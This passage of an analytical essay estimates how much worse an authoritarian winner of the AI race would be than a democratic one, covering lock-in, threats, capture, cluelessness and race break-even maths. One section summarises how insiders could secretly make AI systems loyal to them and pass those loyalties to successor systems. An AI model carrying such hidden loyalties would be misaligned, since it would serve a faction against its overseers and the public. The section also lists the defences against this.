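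Sharing power among more people also makes it more likely that the group includes someone who would wreck everything. Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do this, but when its model includes such people, the best number to share power is only about 10,000. After weighing this risk against the benefits of diversity, Forethought suggests 10,000 to a million people, and more once it accounts for fairness and the kind of person who seizes power. A single ruler and a committee both fall far below that range. One destructive person is also more dangerous when everyone commands their own powerful AI than when everyone votes on what one government does, so this risk is a better argument against handing out dangerous weapons than against elections.

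Elections can also obstruct trade by letting a majority ban whatever it dislikes. A minority may then be unable to build what it values most, however much it offers in exchange for permission. A democratic winner gets the benefits of moral trade only if its laws leave people free to do unpopular things with their own share of the resources.

### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, the world is worse by his standards than it would be without Alice. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could therefore lose most of what they own to people with worse values. Coordination can add to the danger, because others can threaten a large group by targeting a goal its members share.

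Carrying out threats is especially harmful if bad things count for more than good things. Suppose that trade under a democratic winner would bring a future worth 0.30, and that an authoritarian winner, with one ruler and nobody to bargain with, would bring one worth 0.05. L is then 83%. Now suppose that the democratic winner's citizens use 2% of all resources to carry out threats, and that a future devoted entirely to carrying out threats would be worth −10. V_D falls to 0.98 × 0.30 − 0.02 × 10, or about 0.09, and L falls to 47%. At 3%, V_D is slightly below zero, so the authoritarian future is better.

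Nobody has a good estimate of how common such threats would be. Forethought has not studied the question closely, and there is little public work on it, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them. A government that could tax everyone might also be able to outlaw extortion, but Forethought is not sure that groups with very different values would agree on such a law or that it would last. A world divided between hostile powers would have even less protection, since none could punish another's threats without risking war.

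## Would either winner's values last, and could a democracy lock in its own?

The calculations so far are based on each winner keeping its character for as long as its choices matter. But very little of the future's value might be lost if an authoritarian winner liberalised after fifty years, and a democratic winner that became a dictatorship might lose as much of it as if the authoritarian state had won. Regimes have always changed eventually, but advanced AI could stop this from happening to either kind of winner.

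### Why past dictatorships softened

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the Soviet Union and China changed because their leaders died and the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev turned against Stalin's legacy, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets soon after Mao's death, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan did not think the regimes had ended because they performed badly, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

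Caplan thought these successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by closing its borders, as North Korea and Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind countries that might one day overthrow it. In a totalitarian world state, officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and the state could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

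Authoritarian governments that leave much of life alone face a milder version of the same dilemma. Many of them make their citizens fairly prosperous, so they can let people see the outside world with less risk. Foreign examples therefore give less reason to expect China to liberalise today than they did in Mao's time.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He admitted these were guesses, and wrote on Econlib (2008), an economics website, that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The ratio between the last two figures is more useful than any single figure. By his estimates, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely if the world comes under one government as it is if the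 number of countries does not decline. An AI winner of either kind would bring the world close to having a single government.

### How AI could stop a regime from changing

Caplan was not very worried about better surveillance, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had already kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the danger to such regimes came from secret sceptics who rose to the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic screening might one day keep such people out of power, he thought, and longer lives for leaders might put off the problem of succession altogether.

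AI could solve the same problem without changing anyone's brain. The main statement of this argument is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all the work people do. Forethought summarises how a dominant power could use it to preserve a constitution:

1. The power trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
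2. It builds its police and armed forces out of robots and AI systems that obey the constitution, and that consult the enforcing AI when the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the enforcing AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that newer systems have not drifted from their goals as they learned.

Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant in the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

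The rulers might not need to die or retire either. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Rulers who did die could choose what their successors wanted, because most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers would choose their preferences. Governments might eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictatorship that did this would hardly need surveillance, since its subjects would sincerely support it, and it would have no dissidents to start reforms later.

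A ruler would not need all of this technology immediately after winning. Forethought describes a government that can at first be confident of staying in power for only 10 years. If it uses those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40, it may never lose power. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks that someone could already reach it.

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out, so it can occur in a society that is still changing. By this definition, a dictator has locked in his subjects' subjection if he could free them but almost certainly won't. Forethought expects events this century, mostly other than extinction and AI takeover, to remove about a third of the variance in the future's possible value, which is a large share for one century but leaves most of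 the variance for later.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), object that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes the hardest step, which is the existence of an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and they would rather ask how one could arise. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that anybody will win the AI race outright, but L already assumes that somebody does.

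### Would competition wear the values away?

Values can also disappear because people who hold them lose out to people who don't. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an early example. Farmland fed more people than hunting grounds, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers fled, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice.

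Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. For example, digital minds that worked harder could earn more and make more copies of themselves, while traits that didn't help them earn more would gradually vanish. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, these minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Similarly, space settlers who used resources only to spread further might displace settlers who wanted to use them for anything else.

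Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong cooperation among independent powers, or weapons and distances that favour defence so heavily that people can ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as all three being absent. If there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that cooperation then fails, and a 50% chance that defence is then too weak, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. These figures are only an illustration, since Assadi gives no estimate.

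The winner of the AI race would be something like a world government, so it could in principle suppress the competition that Assadi describes. Assadi grants that AGI might help a civilisation preserve its values, since AI systems need not age and their owners could reset any that drifted. The danger from competition is greater for a winner whose dominance is incomplete, or one that lets settlers leave for other stars without keeping control of them. A world government could also break up, and even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for a tiny part of the time during which Earth can support life.

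In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill's warnings about lock-in mix up two processes. An immortal power might take over and forbid any change in values, or competition in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common. Values stop changing in both cases, but L depends entirely on who the victor is if the victor fixes its own values, whereas competition may lead to much the same result whoever won.

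In the earlier example, V_D is 0.10 and V_A is 0.05. If there is also a 50% chance that competition takes over and leads to a future worth 0.05 whoever wins, V_D falls to 0.075 while V_A stays at 0.05. The absolute gap halves to 2.5 percentage points, and L falls from 50% to 33%.

### What voters would have fixed in 1800, 1950 and 2026

A democratic winner could use an enforcing AI to protect its constitution, and the people writing that constitution would probably believe they were protecting freedom. The history of the United States suggests they might also protect injustices.

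In 1800 nearly all American voters were white men, and many states required voters to own property or pay taxes. The Constitution guaranteed religious freedom and trial by jury. It also required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808. An AI that enforced this text as its drafters understood it would have returned people to slavery as reliably as it protected religious freedom.

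The constitution allowed amendments, which later generations might have used to correct it, but politicians can also use amendments to prevent correction. In March 1861, hoping to avoid a civil war, two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. War began before enough states had ratified it. With an AI to enforce the amendment, an elected legislature could have made slavery permanent.

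Voters in 1950 would have written a much better constitution, one that outlawed slavery and let women vote. But every American state still treated sex between men as a crime, and most banned interracial marriage. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of such marriages in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in national elections by two to one in 1959, then accepted it by a similar margin in 1971. If an AI had permanently limited the Swiss electorate to men in the 1950s, the 1971 vote would not have counted.

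Nobody can list the mistakes in a constitution written in 2026 with the same confidence. Factory farming is an obvious candidate, since most voters buy its products. The legal status of digital minds is another, because voters might settle it permanently before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer. Voters in 1800 and 1950 were right to want some of their principles to last for ever, but they could not tell which of them deserved to.

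A majority might also make its views permanent without voting to do so. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. Moral progress may work similarly. If parents and companies could choose the next generation's values, they would probably choose values like their own, and a society with free elections could stop producing people who disagreed with the majority. People might also be able to make their own views permanent, and Forethought expects some to face social pressure to do this with their abhorrence of views their community condemns.

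Yet refusing to lock anything in is also risky, because a society that leaves every question open might one day choose fascism. Few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery, and an AI that enforced locked-in rules could also stop a president from cancelling elections. But the same AI could preserve a democracy's mistakes, so a democratic winner would have to weigh the risk of capture against the risk of making those mistakes permanent.

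Majority lock-in lowers L even if nobody seizes power, because it makes a democratic win worth less. Suppose a democratic future is worth 0.10 if people keep revising their views and 0.06 if they lock in their present ones. With a 40% chance of lock-in, V_D is 0.084. If V_A is 0.05, L is about 40%, compared with 50% if there were no chance of lock-in.

### How a democratic winner could stop being democratic

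Seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners failed to take over the Soviet government partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state could demand military AI systems that were loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation of AI they helped build. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

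The report's suggested precautions include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems. A democracy could take all of these before winning, but they would be harder to insist on during a race, when secrecy and a short chain of command look like advantages.

Democracy could also decay without a coup. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that democracy may be a passing phase. Democracies were very rare until about two centuries ago and spread as countries industrialised. If AI takes over most work, it may remove the conditions that helped democracy spread.

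Goldstein and Salib discuss one such condition, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, the threat of revolt can frighten the rich into promising to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich will break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because voters can then set taxes themselves. If robot soldiers made revolt hopeless, the rich would have no reason to make or keep this bargain.

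Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become hopeless, because new technology may make powerful weapons cheaper and so give rulers more to fear from ordinary citizens. Democracy would then survive because almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, which would itself be dangerous. Their stronger argument is that an elected leader needs majority support, so even if one company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over and share the proceeds. That makes Garfinkel's concern about automation much less serious if elections continue, but a leader who already commands an obedient robot army might not hold them.

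Recent trends give no reason to assume democracy will survive. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its report on 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. V-Dem also warned that democracy was eroding in the United States in the first weeks of 2025. Such declines can be temporary. Polish voters removed an increasingly illiberal government in 2023, but they could do so because elections still worked and the government did not control an AI-run state.

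Caplan's chapter comes close to estimating the chance of capture. He expected any world government to begin democratically, since he doubted that one country could keep a technological breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. His 25% for lasting totalitarianism in a world with one country is therefore mostly the chance that a democratic world government would turn totalitarian. He made the estimate in 2008, without today's AI in mind, and he was thinking of a voluntary union. A single country that had defeated its rivals might have fewer internal checks. Caplan advised keeping many independent governments, because a free country elsewhere is a safeguard when one's own fails. A democratic winner with complete dominance would lose this safeguard.

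### Could the winner postpone its decisions?

MacAskill includes "explicitly temporary commitments" in his plans for keeping humanity's options open. A treaty dividing up space, or a constitution for AI, might lapse after a fixed period unless people renewed it. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution should expire after 19 years because the dead have no right to govern the living. Madison replied that frequent expiry would encourage factions and leave people unsure whether their property was safe.

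Expiry dates limit the damage from a majority's mistakes, but they may make it easier for one group to seize control, because whoever holds power when a constitution lapses has a strong influence over what replaces it. A promise to leave after 10 years will also not stop a government that can use those years to secure the next 20, unless somebody else can enforce the promise.

A more ambitious proposal is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that it could be worth spending centuries on this. He now treats it as one possible form of viatopia, his name for a condition from which society can guide itself to a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, hold many moral views, keep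 many options open and make major decisions thoughtfully. A democratic winner could aim for viatopia without agreeing on a final goal.

Goldstein and Salib call these proposals faint-hearted liberalism, because they sound liberal but might need illiberal methods. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times as large after 200 years. A society that wanted to reflect for 200 years before changing that much would have to prevent even ordinary growth, and perhaps ban space settlement and AI development. If reflection only means that free people keep arguing while they get on with their lives, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. AI could do the reflection in an hour, but then somebody would have to decide whether to impose its conclusions or take the liberal option of only publishing them, in which case people might ignore them.

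This criticism is strongest against a reflection that stops everything, and weaker against one that delays only irreversible decisions, such as permanently assigning galaxies to owners or giving an AI an unchangeable constitution. A society could keep growing while it put off those decisions. It would still need a way to restrain people who refused to wait, and whoever held that power might be tempted to keep it.

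Goldstein and Salib's objection to viatopia itself is less convincing. MacAskill has defined viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people whose plan to seize power has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best future, so the plan is worth 10% in expectation. Preserving liberal institutions would certainly bring a society worth 45%. Only the seizure of power could reach viatopia, yet it is plainly the worse plan. But a person who aims for viatopia need not maximise the chance of reaching it above all else, and MacAskill's emphasis on expected value favours the liberal plan.

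Goldstein and Salib instead propose the familiar combination of markets, elections, individual rights and divided powers, adapted to a world with AI. Even if voters don't know the best policy, they can notice that things are going badly and remove the people responsible. This ability becomes more valuable as the future grows harder to predict and bad rulers live longer. Divided powers also make lock-in harder, because lock-in requires a single institution to become dominant.

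The argument is much stronger against capture than against majority lock-in, because voters can notice falling incomes but may never notice that they are mistreating beings who cannot complain. Goldstein and Salib say that their case doesn't depend on moral progress, because markets can satisfy even selfish people's preferences. They concede that lock-in would be more worrying if a good life consists of something other than getting what one wants. If very few possible futures are close to the best one, a society that efficiently satisfies mistaken preferences could miss most of the available value.

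Their institutions would also need some entrenched rules. AI systems could be easy to copy, and their makers could choose how they would vote, so giving each one a vote would let whoever owned the most computers decide elections. Goldstein and Salib suggest changing the voting rules to protect minorities, or putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. If an AI enforced such limits, a mistake in choosing what to put beyond voters' reach could also be locked in.

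### Correcting the regime loss for change

Let D be the value of the future if the world's dominant power stays democratic and A its value if that power stays authoritarian. Suppose that a democratic winner suffers capture with probability c, and that its future is then worth A. Suppose also that an authoritarian winner liberalises with probability d, and that its future is then worth D. The expected values are

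V_D = (1 − c) × D + c × A

V_A = (1 − d) × A + d × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the absolute gap:

V_D − V_A = (1 − c − d) × (D − A)

The possibility of change therefore shrinks the gap by the factor 1 − c − d. The regime loss shrinks by less than the gap does, because capture also lowers V_D. If L₀ is the loss when neither regime can change, the corrected loss is

L = L₀ × (1 − c − d) / (1 − c × L₀)

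If D is 0.10 and A is 0.05, L₀ is 50%. With c at 0.3 and d at 0.1, V_D is 0.085 and V_A is 0.055. The gap falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and L falls to about 35%. The table shows other combinations.

| Chance of capture (c) | Chance of liberalisation (d) | Share of the gap that remains | L if L₀ is 50% | L if L₀ is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 42% | 70% |
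| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 27% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If c and d add up to more than 1, L becomes negative, meaning that the authoritarian winner would be more likely to become democratic than the democratic winner would be to stay democratic. It would be very strange to believe this about most pairs of countries.

History probably makes d look too high. Spain became a democracy soon after Franco died, and Taiwan became one while its rulers relied on a democratic ally for defence. An authoritarian AI winner might have neither a mortal ruler nor a need for foreign allies. It might still liberalise, but only if its rulers wanted to, perhaps because they felt secure or took good advice. The same technology could make a dictator's capture of a democratic winner irreversible, so the democracy would have to stop every attempt.

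The formula also assumes that a captured democracy and an authoritarian winner are equally bad. The captured democracy could be worse if one person controlled it while members of a ruling party shared power in the authoritarian state, since more concentrated power may waste more of the future's value. If a captured democracy's future were worth 0.02 instead of 0.05, V_D would be 0.076 and L would fall from 35% to 28%. If its courts and habits of argument partly survived, the captured democracy would be less bad than the authoritarian winner and L would be above 35%.

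The gap also depends on when lock-in happens. The calculation assumes that each winner changes at most once, but a captured democracy might recover and a liberalised autocracy might relapse. If c and d are the chances per century of switching in each direction, the gap is multiplied by 1 − c − d every century until lock-in. With c at 0.3 and d at 0.1, 60% of the original gap would remain if lock-in came after one century, and about 8% if it came after five.

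## Can the parts be combined into one estimate?

Moral reflection, shared power and the chance of capture all affect how likely a winner is to bring about a near-best future. One estimate can therefore combine them by sorting futures into a few kinds and giving each kind a value and a probability. The inputs here are invented to show how such an estimate works and which of its parts matter most.

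### A worked example

Suppose there are only three kinds of future. A near-best future is worth 1. A mediocre future, in which people live comfortably but miss most of what was possible, is worth 0.05. A bad future, in which suffering outweighs the good, is worth −0.1, slightly worse than extinction.

| Future | Value | Chance under a democratic winner | Chance under an authoritarian winner |
|---|---|---|---|
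| Near-best | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Mediocre | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| Bad | −0.1 | 2% | 6% |

The expected values are

V_D = 0.10 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.05 + 0.02 × (−0.1) = 0.142

V_A = 0.04 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.06 × (−0.1) = 0.079

so L is 1 − 0.079 / 0.142, or about 44%, and the absolute gap is 6.3 points. About 5.7 of those points come from the democratic winner's better chance of a near-best future. Only 0.6 come from its lower chance of a bad one.

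The next table changes one input at a time. Where a probability changes, the chance of a mediocre future makes up the difference.

| Changed input | Regime loss (L) |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Authoritarian winner's chance of a near-best future is 1% | 64% |
| Authoritarian winner's chance of a near-best future is 9% | 11% |
| Authoritarian winner's chance of a bad future is 2% | 40% |
| Authoritarian winner's chance of a bad future is 20% | 59% |
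| A bad future is worth −1 | 80% |
| A mediocre future is worth 0.50 | 10% |

Each percentage point added to the authoritarian winner's chance of a near-best future lowers L by almost 7 points, and L reaches zero when that chance is roughly 10.6%. The democratic winner's chance of a near-best future matters about as much, since halving it to 5% would cut L to 16%. The authoritarian winner's chance of a bad future matters less, with each added percentage point raising L by about 1 point.

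The values given to mediocre and bad futures also strongly affect the estimate, but people can examine those values by asking which gambles they would accept. The chance of a near-best future is harder to estimate because nobody has ever observed a society that achieved most of what was possible, and people living in one might not recognise it. Historians can count the famines and prison camps of past dictatorships, and economists can measure how well people live under different governments, but neither has any record of a near-best outcome.

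The chance is also the product of four others. An authoritarian ruler would have to want moral advice, the advice would have to be right, the ruler would have to act on it, and nobody could have done anything irreversible before then. If each condition has a 45% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the product is about 4%. At 32% each it is about 1%, and at 55% it is about 9%. Few people could say whether a future dictator is 32% or 55% likely to want moral advice, yet errors of that size can move L from 64% to 11%.

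### Counting the same advantage twice

The 10% in the example is an average over everything that might happen to a democratic winner, including capture. Suppose the chance of capture is 30% and a captured democracy has the same 4% chance of a near-best future as an authoritarian winner. A winner that stayed democratic would then need a chance of about 12.6% for the average to be 10%. Because the 10% already accounts for capture, applying the earlier correction for regime change to the finished estimate, with a 30% chance of capture and a 10% chance of liberalisation, would wrongly reduce L from 44% to 31%.

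Reflection and shared power overlap too. Suppose someone concludes that freedom to reflect makes a near-best future 2.5 times as likely under a democratic winner, and separately that shared power does the same. Multiplying the two advantages would lower the authoritarian winner's chance from 4% to 1.6% and raise L to 60%. But sharing power is valuable partly because a larger group is more likely to include people who have reflected well and can trade with or persuade the rest, so multiplying may count much of the same advantage twice. It is safer to describe a whole scenario, including who holds power and how they make decisions, and then judge once how likely it is to end well.

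### The case against trusting the number

Even a careful estimate of this kind rests on intuition about events unlike any in history. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues, as he did in a 2025 series of essays, that people cannot justify intuitive comparisons of consequences on this scale. He addresses impartial altruists, who count everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live.

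DiGiovanni accepts that intuition works well in ordinary life. We can be confident that the next sandwich won't kill us because we understand sandwiches and have eaten many without harm. But nobody understands how a civilisation with superintelligence would develop, and people who try to improve the distant future keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. For example, early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it.

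The AI race is another of DiGiovanni's examples. Altruists had long known that helping the United States win might intensify the race. He cites *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* as a sign that they have become less sure an American project would be much better than a Chinese one. If the benefit of an American win is smaller than they thought, the harm from racing may outweigh it.

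One objection is that some forecasters predict wars and elections much better than chance without modelling every cause. DiGiovanni replies that wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, but the value of a future with superintelligence may depend on mechanisms nobody has thought of. The same forecasters disagree about some risks from AI by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

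DiGiovanni thinks we can't assume that the unknown considerations cancel out just because we have no idea which way they point. On this view, finding a new consideration on one side should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, and it is unclear by how much. DiGiovanni (2025) also argues, in the earlier essay *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, that the considerations we know about are a biased sample, because people notice those that interest them or that their friends discuss. This is a serious problem for estimates of L, which come almost entirely from two English-language websites with many of the same readers.

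### When the range includes zero

Someone who can't choose between 1% and 12% for the authoritarian winner's chance of a near-best future could keep the whole range. Twelve percent isn't absurd, because a secure ruler might follow excellent AI advice while a democratic majority made its present views permanent. With the other inputs unchanged, L would range from 64% if the chance is 1% to about −9% if it is 12%.

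This is an example of imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Each distribution gives its own V_D, V_A and L. DiGiovanni thinks our evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others, so picking one would be arbitrary. The range does not mean that more thought would reveal a true value of L inside it.

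He compares options using the maximality rule, under which one is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. By this rule, if the range for L includes zero, neither winner is better. Andreas Mogensen had already argued in "Maximal Cluelessness" that this rule, together with our ignorance of our actions' indirect effects, is hard to reconcile with many of the priorities effective altruists propose.

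An unsettled comparison doesn't mean the two futures are equally good. Suppose a reform would raise the value of the democratic future from 0.142 to 0.145. If the two futures had been equal, the reform would make the democratic one better. But V_A is 0.155 at the 12% end of the range, so the democratic future still isn't better under every distribution, and the comparison remains unsettled.

A person can have no idea how good the future will be and still be confident about which winner would do better, so great uncertainty about the future does not by itself put zero inside the range for L. In the earlier example about moral reflection, L stayed at 80% for someone who counts only near-best futures, however likely reflection was to succeed. The sign of L is in doubt only if the authoritarian winner would do better on some plausible account, as it would on the one about AI advice and a complacent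 majority.

DiGiovanni's own model shows how a range of estimates can leave an action's effect in doubt. It assigns a range of worth, in units chosen for the model, to futures in which different groups permanently fix their values and settle space. The future is worth between 0.2 and 2 if benevolent humans do this, between −0.5 and 0.1 if malevolent humans do, and between 0 and 1 if AI systems that have taken over do. DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

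He applies the model to work to keep AI under human control. Suppose this work makes takeover 2 percentage points less likely and benevolent human rule 1 point more likely, and most of the remaining probability goes to futures worth nothing. If takeover is worth 0.7, the work does good when benevolent rule is worth 2 and harm when it is worth 0.2.

Yet the same ranges are enough to rank the two human groups, since the worst benevolent future is better than the best malevolent one. If a democratic winner were more likely to be benevolent under every distribution, and the winners differed in no other way, L would be positive. DiGiovanni would presumably object that they differ in many other ways. But his argument is mainly about whether actions do good, which requires knowing both which outcome is better and whether an action would bring it about. L requires only comparing the outcomes, so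 it is easier to estimate, though still hard.

### Should one pessimistic distribution have a veto?

The maximality rule lets a single distribution block a comparison on which all the others agree. Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, finds this implausible, particularly since the edges of the set of distributions are vague. If the democratic winner is better when the set stops at 10% for the authoritarian winner's chance, but the two are incomparable when it extends to 11%, then an arbitrary choice about where to stop changes the verdict.

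Vinding prefers to say that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree, and suggests comparing the midpoints of their ranges as one simple method. When the authoritarian winner's chance runs from 1% to 12%, V_A ranges from about 0.051 to 0.155. Its midpoint, 0.103, is below the democratic winner's 0.142, so by this method the democratic winner is better despite the overlap.

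The midpoint method has an odd flaw in that adding the same background events to both options can reverse their order, because the events may be good under the distributions where one option does badly and bad under those where it does well. Vinding replied that this might be acceptable, and that other graded methods might do better. DiGiovanni worried that the ends of the range may be too vague for anyone to locate the midpoint. The flaw seems more acceptable than letting every outlier block a conclusion, but the vagueness is a real difficulty here, since the evidence doesn't rule out 15% much more firmly than 12%.

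Vinding's essay shared second place among 76 entries in a competition linked to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* of August 2026. The three judges, who included Mogensen, said the winning essays had not changed their minds significantly, though one of the judges was DiGiovanni, whose own argument was being criticized.

### Do today's governments tell us anything?

Real estimates to replace the invented inputs would have to come largely from experience with past and present governments, and superintelligence might make that experience irrelevant. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Mitchell Porter suggested that political differences would shrink to almost nothing, and pointed out that neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers was written with godlike agents in mind. Another commenter, sanyer, argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence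 in a democracy would have such an advantage over everyone else that the usual checks and balances would collapse.

If these arguments are right, the two winners are more alike and L is closer to zero. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the type of government makes no difference would put V_A halfway between 0.079 and 0.142, the value for a democratic winner. That lowers L from 44% to 22%. L falls to zero only for someone who is certain that the type of government makes no difference.

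That certainty would be hard to defend. L assumes that humans keep control of AI, so a superintelligence would still follow somebody's instructions, and present institutions influence whose instructions those are. One reply to sanyer imagined a superintelligence that gave everyone more influence than elections do now, by finding better ways to combine their preferences, but sanyer thought its makers were much more likely to align it with themselves. Even if that is right, a free press and independent courts might stop some makers from doing so.

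Predicting from current leaders is riskier than predicting from institutions. One draft of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* projected each government's present conduct into the future, from the persecution of Uyghurs to American sanctions, but the writer abandoned it because it was unclear which projections were reasonable. Another commenter in the earlier thread expected American voters to have several chances to change direction before anything became permanent, and China's citizens perhaps none. If so, the current American government is an especially poor guide to V_D.

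### Why people might estimate it anyway

A government that refuses to estimate L still has to decide how hard to race, and its decision will make sense only for some values of L. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but denies that having to choose gives them a reason to think one option has better consequences. They can decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion. He is right, but this is little help to anyone who has already appealed to the long-run future. An official who says that democracies must race because an authoritarian victory would ruin the long-run future is claiming that L is large, even without giving a number, and should explain why.

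Rough numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts L at 64% and another at 11%, and their only disagreement about the worked example is the authoritarian winner's chance of a near-best future. They agree on the chance of a bad future, so they can stop arguing about prison camps and discuss whether a secure ruler would listen to moral advice. If they had only called an authoritarian victory "catastrophic" or "somewhat worse", they might never have discovered where they disagreed. Others may quote the 64% without its assumptions, so anyone who publishes such a figure should also publish its range and inputs.

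### How to get better estimates

The existing figures come from people who answered different questions, so an obvious improvement would be to survey many people using the same one. The organisers could define a democratic and an authoritarian winner, tell everyone to assume that humans keep control of AI, and give extinction a value of zero. They could then ask separately how likely each kind of future is and how valuable it would be, which would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about ethics. Asking for the chance of capture as well would show whether people had included it in their other answers.

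The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, would suit this kind of question. Participants answer privately and give reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of prestige and of whoever speaks first, which are both problems in a comment thread. Organisers could also calculate L from each participant's separate answers and compare it with that participant's direct estimate. Someone who estimated 80% directly but whose separate answers implied 15% could then reconsider both.

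The choice of judges matters as much as the procedure. A panel should include political scientists and historians of dictatorship, as well as people from China, India, Africa and the Middle East, who may disagree with Americans about what an American victory would mean for them. It should also include Confucian, Buddhist, Muslim and Christian thinkers alongside utilitarians and liberals, because they would value the same future differently. Participants living under authoritarian governments would need anonymity, or they would mainly write what they considered safe. Reporting the results by moral view would be more useful than reporting a single average, which could hide that one group expects almost no loss while another expects nearly all the value to be lost.

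Agreement on such a panel would not prove its members right, since nobody can check a forecast about the value of the far future. But forecasters could predict some of the steps leading there, such as whether leaders act on AI advice that contradicts them or whether voters extend legal protection to digital minds, and find out within a few years how well they did.

DiGiovanni suggests testing the forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have overturned their basic assumptions. A method that stayed accurate even in the fields where this happened most often would deserve more trust on questions about life after superintelligence. If every method failed in those fields, that would be good evidence for keeping the range for L wide.

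## How large must the loss be before racing is worth its risks?

A government deciding whether to race only needs to know whether L is above the break-even loss, L*, at which racing and restraint have equal expected value. Racing here means developing AI as fast as possible to beat a rival. Restraint means taking more time for safety and accepting a higher chance that the rival wins.

### The break-even loss

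Let p be the chance of AI takeover, and let q be the chance that a democracy wins if there is no takeover. Assume for now that a future after takeover is worth nothing and that somebody wins in every other case. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p) × [q × V_D + (1 − q) × V_A]

An authoritarian winner's future is worth (1 − L) × V_D, so this equals

V_D × (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q) × L]

Let p₀ and q₀ be the chances under restraint, and p₁ and q₁ the chances under racing. The two policies have equal value when L is

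L* = (p₁ − p₀) / [(1 − p₀)(1 − q₀) − (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁)]

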